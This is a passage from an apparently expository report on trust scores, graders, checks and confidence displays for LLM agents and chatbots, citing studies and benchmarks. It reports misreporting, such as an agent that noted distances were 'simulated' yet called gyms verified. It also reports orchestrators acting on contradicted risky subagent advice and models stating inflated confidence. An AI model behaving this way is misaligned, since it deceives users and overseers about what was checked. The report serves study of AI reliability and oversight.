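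Agents may also fail to use evidence they have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of those 68, an agent received this evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

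These figures come from failed runs only, so they don't show how often contradicting evidence keeps a run from failing. A language model did the annotation, and no human has yet checked a sample of it. The paper also reports, from a simple text search, that in 25 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A score based on the agents' replies would not apply to such an answer.

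### How errors accumulate over steps

If each step of a ten-step task is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, all ten steps are right in about 74% of runs (0.97¹⁰). A gate that accepts 97% accuracy at every step therefore lets an error through in about one run in four. For the whole task to succeed 97% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

Errors are seldom independent, however. If all ten steps fail on the same 3% of tasks, 97% of runs succeed, but if no two errors fall in the same run, only 70% do. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out value-added tax, also notes that dependence between errors can raise or lower the result. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) treats the simple product as "an intuition pump" for this reason. Even if an early error spoils every later step, the success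 rate is still 74% as long as each step is right 97% of the time when its input is right, because the run has already failed at the first error.

If a check at the end finds and repairs half of the failed runs, success rises from 74% to about 87%. If a check after every step instead finds and repairs half of the errors, each step becomes 98.5% reliable and the whole task succeeds about 86% of the time. Checking after each of the ten steps is therefore no better than checking once at the end, provided that errors are as easy to find and repair at the end as they are right after they occur.

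Singh and Pawar's results suggest that errors are harder to find once later agents have built on them. They planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output across 140 questions. GPT-4o, checking without access to sources, flagged 72.0% of the errors at that stage and 50.9% in the final report. By then, a wrong cost figure might have been used to calculate a growth rate, which in turn was used in a sentence about a company's difficulties.

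Singh and Pawar also compared checks at different points. Without any check, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report. A check after each of the three handoffs reduced this to 16.2%, while a single check at the end left 58.4%. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but the comparison was unfair because the late check could only flag errors, not correct them. Their better evidence for checking early is that the check after the first handoff caught 75.4% of the errors, and adding the other two raised the total only to 76.9%.

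Early checks also make sense because a bad plan affects every later step. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced most unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step. An orchestrator can also act as a check if it reviews replies before combining them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared ways of organising agents across 260 configurations. By their measure, agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a central coordinator.

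### When subagents contradict each other

An orchestrator that consults several subagents can notice when their replies conflict. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how orchestrators respond in this situation, using TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks. In each task, one of four available subagents favoured a risky course of action, while the other three kept to what the user wanted. The researchers tested 16 combinations of eight orchestrators and three harnesses, which are programs that run agents and carry messages between them, and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

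When another subagent contradicted the risky reply, the orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 combinations (range 48.0% to 100.0%). Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which a risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, or about 3% of the valid runs. Often no contradiction reached the orchestrator. When eight orchestrators under one harness could choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any reply. Even when they consulted all four subagents, 48.8% of tasks produced none.

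Consulting all four subagents cut the rate at which orchestrators adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. But when a subagent recommended a dangerous action, a safer reply was available in 84.0% of tasks and determined the outcome in only 25.0%. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before its first action. This rose to 56.5% when it corrected itself afterwards, because the earlier changes were still in place.

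The orchestrators' choices also varied with the subagents' labels. One label gave the model family, which shows whether a subagent is related to the orchestrator's own model. The orchestrators obtained the risky reply in 25.9% of tasks when this label was accurate and in 74.6% when it was reversed. Another label gave a subagent's tier, "frontier" or "efficient", and is the closest thing in TrustFork to a published system score. Reversing it raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator consulted the risky subagent first from 12.3% to 33.9%. In the paper's worked examples, however, the set of models behind the subagents changes along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

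Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with one orchestrator. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements. But two of the four that got worse were scores for harm in the final state, which rose slightly under two of the three harnesses, from 17.6 to 18.1 and from 20.6 to 22.1 out of 100. A language model did all the scoring. It agreed with human experts on whether an orchestrator had acted on a contradicted reply in 92.7% of 96 sampled runs.

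TrustFork did not test trust scores, but a published score beside a subagent's name would be another label. If the orchestrator reads it, a high score could make a bad reply harder to overturn. Keeping the score in the code that decides whether to run a check would be safer, because it couldn't then influence how the orchestrator weighs the replies.

### Running tests and consulting sources

Software can check some outputs without relying on a model. For code, it can run tests, short programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied whether maintainers would accept code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions written by AI. METR concludes that maintainers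 would not merge roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions.

Maintainers can reject code that works but is hard to maintain, so this result doesn't mean that half of the passing code was wrong. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, also had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Still, a gate that merges any code that passes the tests would accept much that maintainers would reject. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that a test written for one specific change can reject other valid solutions.

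Software can check facts against a source. Singh and Pawar used a simple program that compared the figures in each agent's output with reference values. It caught 91.9% of the errors planted in the first agent's output, while GPT-4o caught 72.0%. A cost figure that is 15% too high can look plausible to a model that reasons from general knowledge, but it won't match the company's accounts. The program had the correct values, so 91.9% is closer to an upper limit than to what an office could expect.

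In about a third of the cases that the checks caught in the full pipeline, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent failed to insert the right one, which left a gap in the report. A gap is usually better than a wrong figure because a reader can see it. In the union's system, the equivalent check would compare the number of days with the statute and leave the deadline blank if it found no match.

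### Graders that share the producer's errors

When no test or source is available, a second model can grade the output. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, a model screening 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, would catch about 33 of the wrong answers and reject about 154 right ones. Invented references, which caused most of the problems in the court cases, are also hard for graders to detect. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for checking citations, three models caught between 66% and 73% of the false references that another model had written.

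A grader may miss an error for the same reason that the first model made it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to pass wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. This tendency fell slightly with answers from other families, and grading across families improved accuracy the most.

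In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and asked models to review them. Two reviews by the model that had written the originals caught 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model caught more, but still only 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Song also lacks the raw output of the same-model reviews, which makes those results harder to verify.

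A larger panel adds less than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If judges err independently, the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is 0 and three judges count as three. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but *ρ* was 0.56, so the three counted as only about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

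The panel is still useful. Its majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, the best result of any group Hossain and colleagues tried on those questions. But agreement is weak evidence on questions that every judge might get wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were all right on 290 of 1,000 items and all wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. If the nine gave the same wrong answer each time, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, and a gate that relied on unanimity would pass all 51 errors.

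*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These models seem to share fewer errors than those in the other studies, but a low overlap doesn't establish that their errors are independent. If two independent judges were each wrong on 10% of items, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that at least one of them got wrong.

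How much errors overlap probably depends on the task, so an office can't assume a grader will do as well on the office's material as on a benchmark. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a grader should be tested on errors the producing model actually makes. Planted errors, like those in Song's experiment, may be easier to find. The paper's theory also limits what extra graders can achieve, because if a group of graders always passes a certain kind of error, adding another grader from that group won't catch it.

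### Passing low-scored answers to a stronger model or a person

Software can save work by accepting answers with high scores and sending only the rest to a stronger model or a person. This helps only if wrong answers get low scores, because the second stage doesn't check the answers that passed.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this arrangement with cheap, fast graders called decision models and found only small gains from passing cases to language models. The language models repeated nearly all of the main decision model's confident errors, so asking them for second opinions on more cases would not have helped much. The study treated human raters' grades as correct, although the raters sometimes disagreed with each other. Some of the shared errors may reflect conventions that the raters followed but nobody had written down for the models.

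A person may miss different errors than a model does but, as in the experiment on hard science problems, will still miss many without some means of checking. An orchestrator that asks a clerk to approve the doubtful deadline of "sixty days" should therefore also send the relevant section of the statute. Otherwise the clerk has little more information than the orchestrator had.

### Signed records of origin

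Another safeguard is a record of which system produced an output. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the service that runs an agent digitally signs each output it releases. When one organisation's agent delegates work to another's, both organisations sign the link. If something goes wrong, an investigator can establish who released the output and whether the delegation was authorised. In a test on cloud servers, all 1,000 valid chains passed verification, which took about five milliseconds on average.

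A valid signature on "sixty days" proves that a particular service released those words and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the deadline is sixty days. Liu and Yu say explicitly that a signature can't establish whether an output is safe. Similarly, signing a trust score could keep it attached to an answer as the answer moves from one agent to the next, but the score could still be wrong.

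Proof of origin may even increase reliance on a bad answer. The third remedy in the TrustFork tests kept the subagents' labels and proved that they were genuine. Harm in the final state rose under all three harnesses, though under one it rose only from 16.7 to 16.9. Mao and colleagues suggest that the proof made the labels more credible. The result is a warning but not a firm finding, because the tests used a single orchestrator and the increases were so uneven.

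### When the threshold no longer fits

An orchestrator applies a threshold every time if the threshold is written in ordinary code. People are much less consistent, as the experiment with a search button showed. Software loses this advantage if the threshold is only an instruction in a language model's prompt, because the model may not follow it exactly.

But code will also keep applying a threshold after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the union uses the chatbot from the earlier example, which was right on 99.5% of easy questions, 74.5% of hard ones and 97% overall, and decides that 97% is good enough to skip checks. Then a factory closes, and unusual cases raise the share of hard questions from 10% to 40%. Accuracy falls to 89.5%, and errors rise from 30 to 105 per 1,000 answers. The published score is still 97, so the orchestrator still skips the checks.

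A clerk might become suspicious if the tribunal rejected two claims in a week, but the orchestrator would not respond unless someone had programmed it to. The union could have the software send a random sample of the answers that pass the threshold for an independent check, and switch off unchecked use if too many were wrong. By the rule of thumb given earlier, about 100 checked answers without an error would be enough to show that the error rate was below 3%. The union would have to repeat the check whenever the model or the mix of questions changed.

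## Tests of how well trust scores track errors

A threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to score below it, and that depends on how the score is produced. A program can calculate the score from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, ask the model to rate its own confidence, sample several answers and measure how far they agree, or ask a second model to rate the answer. In their basic form, none of these methods checks the answer against a statute or any other outside source, so a score can suggest which answers need verification but can't replace it.

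### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the dismissed worker's chatbot has written "You must file within" and gives "sixty" a probability of 0.70. A scoring program could use 0.70 as the score for the deadline. For a longer answer, the program can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, or average their logarithms so that long answers don't score lower just for being long.

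These probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. If "sixty days" and "two months" are equally likely, each gets at most half the probability, even though the worker would act the same way on either. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter, but people rarely ask chatbots such questions.

A model can be asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 even when the provider keeps the token probabilities private. But the rating is itself generated text, and it may hardly vary. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 31B for ratings on a set of difficult science and mathematics questions, and more than 98% of the ratings were 100. A threshold can't separate answers that have the same rating, so it is of little use here, as with the chatbot that scored every answer 0.97.

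### Sampling answers and measuring agreement

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the wording problem by measuring uncertainty about meaning. They put the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness so that the answers could differ. A language model or a smaller specialised program then grouped the answers by meaning. Two answers went in the same group if each implied the other, as "twenty-one days" and "three weeks" do.

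The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are. In the simplest version, *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, and

semantic entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

If seven of the worker's ten answers mean twenty-one days and three mean sixty, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. A higher value means a more doubtful answer. The value isn't a probability, so comparing it with the threshold formula requires first checking a sample of answers to see how often those with a given entropy are right.

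The method is designed to catch *confabulations*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked Llama 2 70B what the protein STARD10 does, it described a different function each time, and the entropy was high. But the grouping can go wrong. Some answers about the launch of BSkyB's digital service gave only the year, 1998, while others gave 1 October 1998. The program put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as a confabulation, so a gate using this score would have stopped it wrongly.

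Longer texts take more work because they may contain both correct and incorrect sentences. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. A short biography with seven claims would need at least 21 extra answers.

### A second model and a commercial score

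A second model can also rate an answer, although the tests on software showed that such graders often share the first model's errors. Cleanlab's guide *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* describes a commercial service of this kind, which gives any answer a single score between 0 and 1, whichever model or person wrote it. By default, the service runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The guide attributes the scores to "state-of-the-art uncertainty estimation" without giving a formula, so customers see the combined score but not the signals behind it.

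In one of the guide's examples, a chatbot correctly answers that placing a GPS tracker on a car without a warrant would violate the Fourth Amendment of the US Constitution, and the answer scores 0.765. In another, the chatbot adds two eight-digit numbers, and its total, which is 100 too high, scores 0.245. Cleanlab suggests using high-scored answers directly and sending low-scored ones to a person. Software could also add a warning, use a standard reply or ask for more detail. The guide's sample code warns the user about scores below 0.7, which would pass the legal answer and flag the sum.

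A correct but trivial sum, 100 + 300 = 400, scores 0.938. If the union treated the scores as probabilities and applied its 0.997 threshold for filing deadlines, it would send this sum to a clerk. Cleanlab recommends first comparing scores within a set of answers and choosing a separate threshold for each application. That advice is sensible, but it rules out a common threshold for all users. The examples come from the vendor and illustrate how the service works, but they don't measure how often it is right.

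### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, a researcher sorts answers into bins by score and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers. The researcher then averages these gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers a score of 0.9, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives another 40 a score of 0.6, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. With all 100 answers in one bin, the average score would be 0.78, the accuracy 0.74 and the error only 0.04, because the second group's underconfidence partly cancels the first group's overconfidence.

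Expected calibration error can also be low when the few highest-scoring answers, the ones a strict threshold lets through, are poorly calibrated. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers score 0.999 and one of the 20 is wrong. The gap between score and accuracy in that bin is 0.049, but it adds only about 0.001 to the expected calibration error. A threshold of 0.997 would pass those 20 answers, even though 5% of them are wrong.

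The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUROC, measures discrimination. The curve shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that would pass at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Yona and colleagues used AUROC in their simulation.

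For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in five of the six, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Farquhar and colleagues also measured *rejection accuracy*, the accuracy of the answers that remain after a system withholds the most doubtful ones. For the five answers above, accuracy is 60% before any are withheld. Withholding the lowest-scored answer raises it to 75%, withholding the next lowers it to 67%, and withholding the third raises it to 100%. Rejection accuracy is closer than AUROC to what a user of a gate would experience at a particular threshold.

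### Results for semantic entropy and reported confidence

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. The three main alternatives, including one that used token probabilities without grouping the answers by meaning, scored about 0.69 to 0.70. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all far weaker than current ones. An AUROC of 0.790 is typical of the scores that Yona and colleagues reviewed.

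Reported confidence did worse in Kumaran's June 2026 study at Google DeepMind, which covered eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and a preview of Gemini Flash 3. The study tested whether a confidence rating reflects the chance that an answer is right or the model's readiness to commit to that answer. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about the second stage. Later it saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a fictitious user or replaced it with "I don't know".

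Kumaran calculated one AUROC for how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones and another for how well they separated committed answers from withheld ones. The AUROC for commitment was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. Four of the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. On questions with fixed options, their ratings had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68 for correctness, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for their token probabilities. The token probabilities predicted commitment and correctness about equally well.

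The gap could arise even if the ratings are only noisy estimates of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60, for example, its ratings will predict that decision perfectly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with 0.49.

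This is good evidence for the claim in the study's title if token probabilities capture most of the available evidence about correctness. They seem to capture less of it in models that write out their reasoning, where uncertainty is spread over the whole text. In four of seven comparisons on such models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. Using the model's internal state may not solve the problem either. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier applied to the internal activity just after an answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

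When a trust score is used to decide whether to act on an output unchecked, its weak link with correctness matters more than its strong link with commitment. An orchestrator that asks a subagent how sure it is will get a number that partly predicts whether the subagent would give the same answer again. The number still has some value, since the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination. None of the eight models leads the current factuality ranking described below, so the leading models may give better ratings.

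### Errors that scores miss

If many web pages repeat an outdated sixty-day limit and the chatbot learned it from them, all ten sampled answers may give sixty days. The semantic entropy is then zero, and the token probability and stated confidence are probably high, even though the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not help with systematic errors like this one.

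Semantic entropy nevertheless outperformed methods that can detect other kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that arbitrary errors were a major category in the models they tested. If newer models' errors are less often arbitrary and more often consistent, semantic entropy would catch a smaller share of them.

One way to catch confident errors is to estimate how far the model may be from the best possible model. In March 2026, MIT News reported on a measure of total uncertainty that combines this estimate with the uncertainty arising from the prompt. On ten common tasks, including question answering, translation and mathematics, the combined measure identified unreliable outputs better than either part alone. The result is promising, but a better average over ten tasks doesn't show how many consistent errors the measure still misses.

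Scores can also fail on questions unlike those used to develop them. One alternative to semantic entropy, a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers, performed worse on questions from a different set. Semantic entropy can be calculated without such examples, but converting it into a probability that an answer is right requires them. If the union finds that answers with an entropy below 0.3 are right 98% of the time in ordinary dismissal cases, it still knows little about how often they are right for dismissals after a factory closure.

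*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 methods for measuring uncertainty in language models. It criticises the field for testing these methods on benchmarks unlike real use and for optimising measures that may not reflect any benefit to users. For example, a method with a higher AUROC on trivia questions may not help someone prepare a tribunal claim.

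Trust scores are even harder to test on open-ended advice. Suppose the worker asks whether to settle or go to a hearing. Ten sampled answers might recommend different but defensible courses, so the entropy would be high even though none is wrong. If all ten told her to see a lawyer, the entropy would be zero, but she would have learned very little. Expected calibration error and AUROC can't be used to compare trust scores here, because both require someone to label each answer right or wrong. Splitting the advice into claims would help with its legal deadlines and sums of money, but not with the recommendation itself.

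### What a published system score leaves out

A published system score combines results from many tasks, so someone has to choose the tasks and their weights. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this. In November 2026, its Intelligence Index averaged nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. One test of factual knowledge made up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and only 5% for avoiding hallucinations.

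These weights can hide a large change in reliability. If a model's hallucination rate rises from 10% to 40%, its index falls by 1.5 points. A ten-point improvement on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with a weight of 15%, would cancel the fall. Someone who uses the index to decide whether to trust a legal deadline the model gives would see no change.

The choice of tests also limits the index. It consists mainly of English text and leaves out Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, in which a task scores zero if the answer contains a material hallucination. The index can still serve its purpose as a guide to general ability, but it is a poor substitute for evidence about a particular kind of question, as the earlier example of a misleading average showed.

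A score also applies to only one version of a model at one setting. If a provider replaces the model behind a chatbot, or runs it with less computation to save money, the old score no longer describes what users get. The tests change too. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade some of its tests, and scores rose slightly, although the rankings stayed much the same. A model that had scored just below a fixed threshold could therefore have passed it without any change in its answers.

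### A public ranking of factuality

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's factual knowledge test, which also has its own public ranking. The first version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each question has one short correct answer. Models answer without search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

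The main score, now called the net score, is

100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer neither gains nor loses points. The ranking also lists accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a *hallucination rate*, the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model did not get fully right. A hallucination rate of 10% therefore doesn't mean that 10% of the model's answers are wrong.

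The table gives the leader that Artificial Analysis listed for each measure in April 2026, in *AA-Omniscience*, in early September, and in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November.

| 2026 | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
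| November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

Each time, a different model led on each of the three measures. In November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and a net score of 46, which together imply that about 22% of its responses were incorrect. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Carbon would be much safer for someone who doesn't check its answers, although Fable 5.1 would be more useful to someone who checks every one.

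A low hallucination rate can also come from declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, gave incorrect answers to only 1% of the questions it did not get right, so it must have declined or only partly answered nearly all the rest. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have had a net score of zero and placed fourth among the 36 models they first tested. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about people, places and other subjects, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the subject correctly in 38.8% of cases. Llama declined more questions, and its hallucination rate was 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. But Claude Sonnet 4 declined almost half the questions, which would frustrate many users.

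Models have made real progress on AA-Omniscience. The best net score on the first version of the test rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026. Version 1.1 has only 3,000 questions and leaves out many that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on it, and their scores aren't directly comparable with the November figures. Models do about as well on version 1.1's private questions as on its public ones, so memorised public answers probably don't explain the scores.

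Even so, the ranking is limited evidence about any one answer. The questions are deliberately hard, and a chatbot with a search tool might do much better on a question about a filing deadline. Results also differ between fields. When the test launched, models from three companies led in its six domains, and Jackson and colleagues advise choosing a model to suit the task.

Hallucination rankings can differ in what they measure. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes one that the company Vectara has run since 2023. This ranking tests whether a model's summary stays faithful to the document it summarises. A faithful summary of an outdated guide to employment law would score well and still give the worker the wrong deadline. The paper also reports that automated detectors and model judges still struggle to identify hallucinations, which limits how precise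 any such ranking can be.

### Trustworthiness and useful ranking

B Murthy and Sanneman (2025), in *LLMs Need to Go Beyond Computational Confidence Metrics to Establish Trust*, argue that current scores cover only one dimension of trust. They consider computed scores insufficient to measure trustworthiness or to help users match their trust to what a system can do.

Part of this objection depends on how well calibrated the score is. If a score of 0.97 were calibrated on questions like the worker's, it would already reflect the risk that the chatbot had used an old statute or the law of another country. But she could not learn from the score whether the provider corrects reported errors, or who would compensate her for a missed deadline. The main issue in *Moffatt* was who was responsible for compensation, which no estimate of accuracy could have settled.

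One view is that a trust score can serve as a gate without establishing trustworthiness, as long as it ranks answers well enough for people to check the ones most likely to be wrong. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* takes this practical view and describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". It treats the score as one of several layers of protection that reduce the risk from hallucinations without eliminating it.

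The reply is convincing if the aim is to decide what to check first. A clerk with time to check 200 of 1,000 answers should check the 200 with the lowest scores, and she needs only the ranking to do that. But the gate also permits people to leave the other answers unchecked, so the union must know how many of those are wrong.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, that the score has an AUROC of 0.79 (the average for semantic entropy), and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A gate that holds back 20% of the right answers would then stop about 31 of the 50 wrong ones, and the error rate among the answers that pass would fall from 5% to about 2.5%. That reduction could be well worth having for spreadsheet formulas or internal notes. To meet the filing deadline's limit of about 0.28%, however, the gate would have to hold back about 95% of the right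 answers, which would save the union very little checking.

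## Experiments that show people a score, a hedge or a warning

Even a score that tracks errors well helps the dismissed worker only if it changes what she does with the chatbot's answer. Researchers can test this by showing some people an answer with a score, a highlight or a warning, showing others the answer alone, and comparing their decisions. Many studies measure only how much people trust the system, which seems easier to change than their decisions.

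Research on showing people an AI's confidence began before chatbots. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy as evidence that displaying this confidence can calibrate people's trust. But people's trust can become better calibrated without their decisions improving.

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on her own, and an AI gives her 100 answers with calibrated scores, half of them 0.9 and half 0.7. If she can't see the scores and knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time, she accepts every answer and gets 80 right. If she can see the scores, she correctly trusts the 0.7 answers less, but they are still more likely to be right than her own, so she accepts everything again and gets the same 80 right. About 15 of the 0.7 answers are wrong, but all 50 have the same score, so she needs other evidence to pick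 out the 15.

If the lower half had scored 0.5 instead, she would have raised her total from 70 to 75 by answering those questions herself. The score would also have helped if she had been able to check answers and had used it to choose which ones to check. A displayed score therefore improves decisions only if some answers score low enough that the person should treat them differently, and the person does.

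### A confidence figure beside the answer

People tend to overestimate how accurate chatbots' answers are, according to research that Zhou and colleagues cite, including a 2025 paper by Steyvers and others. Showing people the model's own confidence might correct this if that confidence matches how often the model is right. Sun, Li and colleagues tested the idea on 1,364 people and analysed the results of 1,161 in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025).

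The researchers generated yes-or-no questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a public database, so that models would have to reason and not just recall an answer. Each participant answered ten questions, estimated the chance that each answer was right, and could later revise. A control group revised without new information. A second group first saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third group also saw the model's stated probability that its answer was right.

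| What people saw before revising | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing new | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Answer and stated confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

Compared with the control group, people who saw the answer alone were more accurate by 5.6 percentage points and those who also saw its confidence figure by about 7, but the difference between the two was not significant. Overconfidence, the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy, rose by 4.2 points with the answer alone and 7.6 with the confidence figure, a significant difference.

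The confidence figures were far too high. GPT-4o's averaged 94%, for example, but it got 68% of the questions right. The figures were still useful, because models were right nearly 80% of the time when their confidence was above 90%, and only about half the time otherwise. Anyone who knew this could have treated a stated confidence of 85% as about a 50% chance of being right.

When the model's confidence was 90% or less, seeing its answer did not improve participants' accuracy, whether or not the confidence figure was visible. Their overconfidence on these answers rose by 13.3 points without the figure and by 16.0 points with it. Participants had no way to know the model's record, and without that knowledge, a figure such as 85% probably looks like a recommendation.

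Among the people who had been least sure of their own answers, accuracy rose by 8.6 points with the model's answer alone and by 11.9 with the confidence figure as well, which is some evidence in the figure's favour. Perhaps the figure made them more willing to accept good answers. But their overconfidence also rose, by 7.0 points with the answer alone and 14.1 with the figure. People who saw the figures also came to spend less time on their own first answers than the other groups did, although there was no such difference in the first round. Sun and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to the model's answers and confidence sped them up.

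Participants could not look anything up, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra confidence makes people check less. Under the threshold formula, someone who is 84.5% sure of her answers should skip a five-minute check that finds 90% of errors if an error would lose her less than about 36 minutes. If her answers are actually right 69.9% of the time, she should check once an error would lose her more than about 18 minutes. Her overconfidence would therefore lead her to skip a worthwhile check when an error would lose her between about 18 and 36 minutes.

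### Learning to correct a biased score

An inflated score might do less harm to people who use it often, because they could learn to discount it. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*, using a simulated AI rather than a language model. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's claim about which colour had more dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the claim was correct. They were told immediately whether their judgment was right, and earned a cent if it was.

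The colours had equal numbers of dots, so watching closely did not help. The AI was right half the time, and the confidence figure was the only clue to whether a claim was correct. Each participant saw one of four kinds of figures. The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly.

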